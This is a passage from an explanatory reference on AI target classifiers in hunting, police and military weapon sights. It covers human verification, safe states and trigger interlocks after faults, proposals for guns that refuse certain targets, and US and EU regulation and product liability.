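The hunter may also look less carefully because the scope is there. If this raises the hunter's miss rate from 5 to 20 percent, the hunter and scope together miss 20 people instead of 5, even if their errors are independent and the hunter heeds every warning.

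The 5 percent is an assumption, and people the scope misses are very rarely shot. At Pennsylvania's 2025 rate, 100,000 hunters would shoot about 0.36 people a year after mistaking them for game, so 100,000 perfect scopes could prevent at most that many shootings. In the risk budget, the same number of scopes missed 10,000 people in 100 hours of use each. If 100 hours is a year's hunting, and a wrong label persuades just one hunter to fire at one of those 10,000 people, the scopes have done more harm than they could have prevented. Pennsylvania's rate comes from a single year and covers all licensed hunters, so it may be too low for turkey hunters.

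### When is a person a real check?

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that meaningful control requires someone to verify the result independently, and that a person's presence or formal right to veto is not enough. They also cite psychological research showing that people who have no real influence on a decision get bored and approve whatever the system proposes.

The missile experiments support the first point. Participants made the final decision in every round and mostly agreed with the robot. The experiments don't test the claim about boredom, because 12 rounds don't take long and participants took the task seriously.

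The counterargument is that people and networks make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Stadelmann and colleagues themselves stress this difference. A network may label a person in the open as a deer because of an unusual jacket, a mistake almost any hunter would notice. The cadets' results also suggest that at least some people can use advice without following it blindly.

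The two sides are easier to reconcile if the value of a human check depends on what the person can see or know that the classifier can't. A hunter who looks only at the thermal display sees the same few pixels the network receives. If brush hides most of a person's heat, both will probably miss the person, and the joint miss rate moves from 0.05 percent towards 1 percent. Looking through ordinary binoculars in daylight adds information, and so does knowing where the rest of the group is standing. Bryant reports that what soldiers learn before a mission about the terrain and who is in the area contributes a great deal to correct identification, and that technical aids do nothing to support this knowledge.

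Practice could also give hunters a reason to doubt the label. Stadelmann and colleagues propose that people train with their AI system in realistic exercises until they know when it tends to fail. The example scope could have a practice mode with 100 stored pictures of people, ten of them wrongly labelled. A hunter would see more wrong labels in ten minutes of practice than in a lifetime of hunting. No experiment described here has tested whether this makes hunters better at catching a wrong label during a hunt.

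## What should a weapon do when it detects a fault, and who answers for harm?

A weapon that detects a fault should enter its safe state, the condition that does the least harm, which depends on the use. A scope that only labels targets can show "no identification". A hunting rifle can lock its trigger, because the worst result is usually a missed deer, but a soldier or police officer may die if the weapon won't fire. If someone gets hurt, the person who fired is normally held responsible first. The maker may have to pay too, but that depends heavily on where the accident happens.

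### Lock the trigger or free it?

The earlier rule for setting the threshold uses the probability that the target is a person, but after a fault the network's scores are useless for estimating it. The designer has to use the general rate at which people pull the trigger on someone they shouldn't shoot instead.

Hunters very rarely shoot a person they mistake for game. If each hunter fires five shots a year, Pennsylvania's 2025 rate works out to about one such shooting per 1.4 million shots. At that rate, locking a faulty Version B for the rest of the day is worthwhile only if preventing one such shooting matters more than 1.4 million lost shots. Hunters with ordinary rifles accept the same risk every time they hunt.

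But those hunters know that nothing is checking their target. A hunter who still counts on the interlock may look less carefully. Version B should therefore lock the trigger, show the fault, and unlock the trigger once the hunter presses a button to confirm that the person check is off. The rifle then works like an ordinary one. The button has to be within reach of the shooting hand in case a boar is charging.

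For a police officer under attack, a wrongly locked trigger can be as bad as a wrong shot. If they are equally bad, locking is better only when more than half of all trigger pulls would hit someone the officer shouldn't shoot. That is very unlikely, so the weapon should stay usable and show a warning. A sight that times the shot, like SMASH, could stop doing so and let the soldier control when the weapon fires.

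The FN launcher is a harder case because locking it when the camera fails would protect people from being hit in the head, but might lead the officer to reach for a pistol. Whether it should lock depends on what else the officer is carrying.

| What happens | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The network is unsure | Shows "no identification" | Shows the same and locks the trigger |
| A fault that a reload may fix | Shows "checking" for about a second | Shows the same and locks the trigger for that second |
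| A fault that remains after the reload | Shows "classifier off" until repair | Locks the trigger until the hunter confirms, then works as an ordinary rifle |
| The battery dies | Goes dark | Stays locked or free, depending on the mechanism |

The last row depends on the lock's mechanical design. If the lock needs power to block the trigger, a dead battery leaves the trigger free, but if it needs power to release the trigger, the rifle won't fire. The FN launcher uses an electrical impulse to block its trigger, which suggests that it fires normally without power.

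### The warning, the self-test and the log

A blank display is a poor warning because it can mean an empty view, an uncertain target or a failed classifier. The scope needs a separate message for each case. A frozen screen is worse because it may still show an old "game animal" label. A small independent circuit could erase the label whenever the processor has not renewed it for a tenth of a second.

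At power-up, the scope can verify the checksums of its weights and code and classify the 21 stored test pictures described earlier, which takes 0.7 seconds at 30 images per second. Version B should also move its trigger lock and use a sensor to confirm that it moved, because checks on the network can't detect a jammed lock. If the lock jams, the rifle could fire even though the scope correctly displays "person".

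A self-test finds only the faults present when it runs, and the Tornado's identification system had passed one too. A scope turned on at noon with a full battery may begin miscalculating at dusk, so it should repeat the tests whenever the hunter isn't aiming. The tests also can't reveal that the model misclassifies people who look different from those in the test pictures.

With a fault log, people can find out afterwards what went wrong. The Debrief reports that the FN launcher's camera already records images when the weapon fires, for use in reviews and court cases. The example scope could store the thermal image at each trigger pull, along with the label, the scores, the battery voltage, the software version and any failed checks. At one byte per pixel, a 640 by 512 image takes up about 0.33 megabytes, so 100 of them need only about 33 megabytes.

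An investigator can then run the stored image through an intact copy of the network. If the copy labels it "person" where the scope displayed "game animal", the scope's hardware probably corrupted the result. If the copy makes the same mistake, the error is in the model, and every scope with those weights needs an update.

### Guns that won't fire at some targets

The constitutional scholar Zaid Al-Ali wants to use the lock to prevent deliberate killing as well as hunters' mistakes. In Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), he proposes "limited-target firearms", whose AI would only prevent shots at certain categories of target, such as children or other obvious civilians. He would begin with research funding and government purchases, and make the technology compulsory in new civilian and military guns only if it was shown to work.

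Al-Ali mainly argues that the law already restricts what people can do with dangerous equipment. Many countries require cars to have automatic emergency braking. Regulators also require oxygen fittings to be incompatible with those for other gases, so a tired nurse can't connect the wrong gas. He argues that many unlawful killings in war come from panic, fatigue or poor training, and that a lock that recognises a child might stop a soldier who fires at a shadow.

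Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, go further and propose an AI that reasons about whether a particular shot is ethical. It would use the doctrine of double effect, an old principle for actions that do both good and harm. Roughly, the doctrine permits such an action if it isn't forbidden in itself and does enough good on balance, and if the person neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means to the good. Bringsjord and colleagues add the condition that the person would rather not have to act at all.

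Two simulations ran on a laptop. In the first, the program proved in less than a second that it must lock an attacker's gun. In the second, it took three seconds to prove that it must not lock the gun of someone shooting the attacker to save four police officers. If the gun stays locked until the proof is finished, that delay could be too long.

The program reasoned from logical formulas about what people knew and intended. The simulations show that a computer can apply the doctrine quickly once it has these facts. A real gun would have to infer them from its sensors, which is harder, and the paper neither explains how it would do this nor measures an error rate.

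### The case against them

The most obvious danger is that the gun locks because it misclassifies the target as someone it must protect. A homeowner facing an intruder, or a soldier facing an armed enemy, could die as a result. Al-Ali accepts that such errors will happen and compares them to the failures of self-driving cars, which society tolerates if the overall harm falls. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a car that brakes without reason usually only slows down, while a gun that locks without reason may leave its user defenceless. The oxygen fitting is even less like the gun, because it doesn't have to recognise anything.

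His example of the shadow also shows the opposite error. The classifier is likely to miss a child in the dark, because the image has few pixels of the child and little contrast. A user who trusts the lock may then take less care, or treat an unlocked trigger as permission to fire.

An attacker could also switch to an older gun, a knife or a vehicle. Al-Ali replies that most crimes are impulsive or opportunistic, so even a small obstacle prevents some of them. This is plausible for a panicking soldier but much less so for someone who has planned a mass shooting for weeks. Another objection is that some makers would leave the AI out. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could spot the weapon on its way. Such surveillance would be far more intrusive than a lock on a gun.

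The last objection is about control, since somebody has to decide which targets are forbidden and a software update could change the list after the owner has bought the gun. Al-Ali considers the harm to human agency speculative compared with the lives at stake. But the US government raises much the same objection as a customer. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify the AI systems used for national security, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

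### Which error rates would decide it?

Let $q$ be the share of trigger pulls aimed at a forbidden target, $s$ the share of those that the gun blocks, and $f$ the share of legitimate shots it blocks by mistake. With $C_m$ as the cost of a wrong shot and $C_b$ as the cost of a wrong lock, the gun does more good than harm if

$$q \cdot s \cdot C_m > (1-q)\cdot f \cdot C_b$$

Suppose that both mistakes are equally bad and that the gun blocks 90 percent of forbidden shots.

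| Forbidden shots per 10,000 trigger pulls | Prevented | Highest acceptable rate of wrong locks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.09% |

To show that wrong locks occur on less than 0.09 percent of legitimate trigger pulls, a maker would need about 3,300 such pulls without a wrong lock, under realistic conditions. Neither Al-Ali nor Bringsjord and colleagues report measurements of $s$ or $f$.

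The other objections change the same numbers. If half of the people whose shots the gun blocks find another way to kill, blocking 180 shots prevents harm in only 90 cases. If users become careless and aim at forbidden targets twice as often, the original 200 shots become 400, and a gun that blocks half of them still fires 200, as many as it would have without the blocking. Measuring these effects would require trials with real users, because a test of the classifier alone wouldn't reveal them.

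A hunting rifle is the easiest case because it only has to distinguish people from everything else, and if it locks by mistake, the hunter usually just loses a deer. A police pistol has to distinguish one person from another, and someone can die if it locks when it shouldn't.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets military policy on weapons that select targets or act partly on their own. It defines failure broadly enough to cover both routes in this reference, including malfunctions and coding errors as well as unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. The directive explicitly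 rules out minimising risk by never engaging a target.

The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it doesn't give numbers for them. It does include something close to a safe state. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or request more input from the operator. It must also give the operator clear feedback on the system's status.

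Testing has to cover hardware and software under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to interfere. After the first operational tests, the military must retest the weapon whenever it is changed, to make sure the change hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. It must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests.

An autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets on its own once switched on, generally also needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the target and the computer only tracks it or times the shot. SMASH is semi-autonomous by its maker's description, so it would need the tests but not the senior approvals.

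The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. News coverage up to early December mentions no new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, who wants to be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

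The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) questioned ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

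Drone defences, the main use of SMASH, are now getting faster approval. A memo signed on 28 September bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids duplicate work when the system is unchanged. But new weights can change how a network responds to faults even when the device looks identical, so a retrained network could go without a new review if reviewers don't treat retraining as a material change.

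### The UN talks after November 2026

No treaty specifically limits how often an autonomous weapon may err. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of arms, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

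About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and the convention decides by consensus (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Negotiators would have to define "unpredictable," including how it relates to a weapon's reliability. A classifier that misses 1 percent of people is predictable on average, but nobody knows in advance which people it will miss. A rifle sight whose user selects every target would probably fall outside such a ban.

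### Who pays in the European Union?

EU Directive 2024/2853 on product liability applies to products that makers place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so the company that trained the network can be liable as well as the company that built the scope. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence.

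A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so. Version B's interlock closely fits that description, so a maker who adds one takes on a clearer responsibility than the maker of Version A.

The victim in a hunting accident is usually someone other than the buyer, and the directive protects them too. The hunter's carelessness doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim. The maker also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale, if it came from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update that the maker could have supplied.

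A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the fault log, and if the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence would hardly help if a classifier failed to recognise a person crouching in brush, since researchers have described that weakness for years.

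The EU AI Act probably adds little. It covers civilian hunting scopes, because its military exemption is limited to AI made exclusively for military use, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control, doesn't include hunting. A scope could then be high-risk only as a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws. One of these, the machinery law, excludes weapons. Another, the radio equipment law, covers scopes with a Bluetooth link but normally lets makers assess their own products. The EU's general product safety rules still apply, and require makers to sell only safe products and report accidents.

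### Who pays in the United States?

The US Consumer Product Safety Act excludes firearms and their components, so the federal product-safety agency can't recall a defective rifle. But a scope sold separately is probably an ordinary consumer product under the act. In 2023 the agency announced a recall of biometric gun safes, another accessory, because unauthorised people could open them.

Injured people sue mainly under state law, which generally recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A memory cell that leaves the factory stuck at 1 would be a manufacturing defect. Training the classifier on pictures that include nobody in a thick jacket might be a design defect, if a reasonable maker would have included such pictures. Hiding a known miss rate could be a failure to warn.

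A federal law of 2005, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, can block such claims. It protects makers and sellers of firearms and their parts from many lawsuits over criminal or unlawful misuse. Its exception for defective products doesn't apply if the shooter's voluntary act was a crime. The Illinois Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009). A boy had removed a pistol's magazine, believed the gun was unloaded and killed his friend. The family argued that the pistol should have had a safety device that prevents firing without a magazine. The court held that the law barred the claim, although the boy hadn't meant to shoot anyone.

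A hunter who shoots a person the classifier mislabelled may also have committed a crime. If a scope had misled the deputy charged over the Wisconsin turkey hunt, the victims' claim against its maker could depend on whether the scope counts as a component part of the gun. A federal court in Nevada decided in 2018 that a bump stock is a component part because it replaces a rifle's ordinary stock. A scope that clips on top is less clearly a component than an interlock connected to the trigger. The law protects manufacturers from such claims only if they have a federal firearms licence, which a company that makes only optics may not have.

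Blocher (2025) argues in the *Texas Law Review* that law and markets sometimes deter safer guns as well as encourage them. A company could be deterred from adding an interlock like the example scope's because, if it failed to recognise a person, the victim's lawyers could point to a specific device that failed. A company that sells an ordinary rifle avoids this risk because it never promised that the rifle would recognise people.
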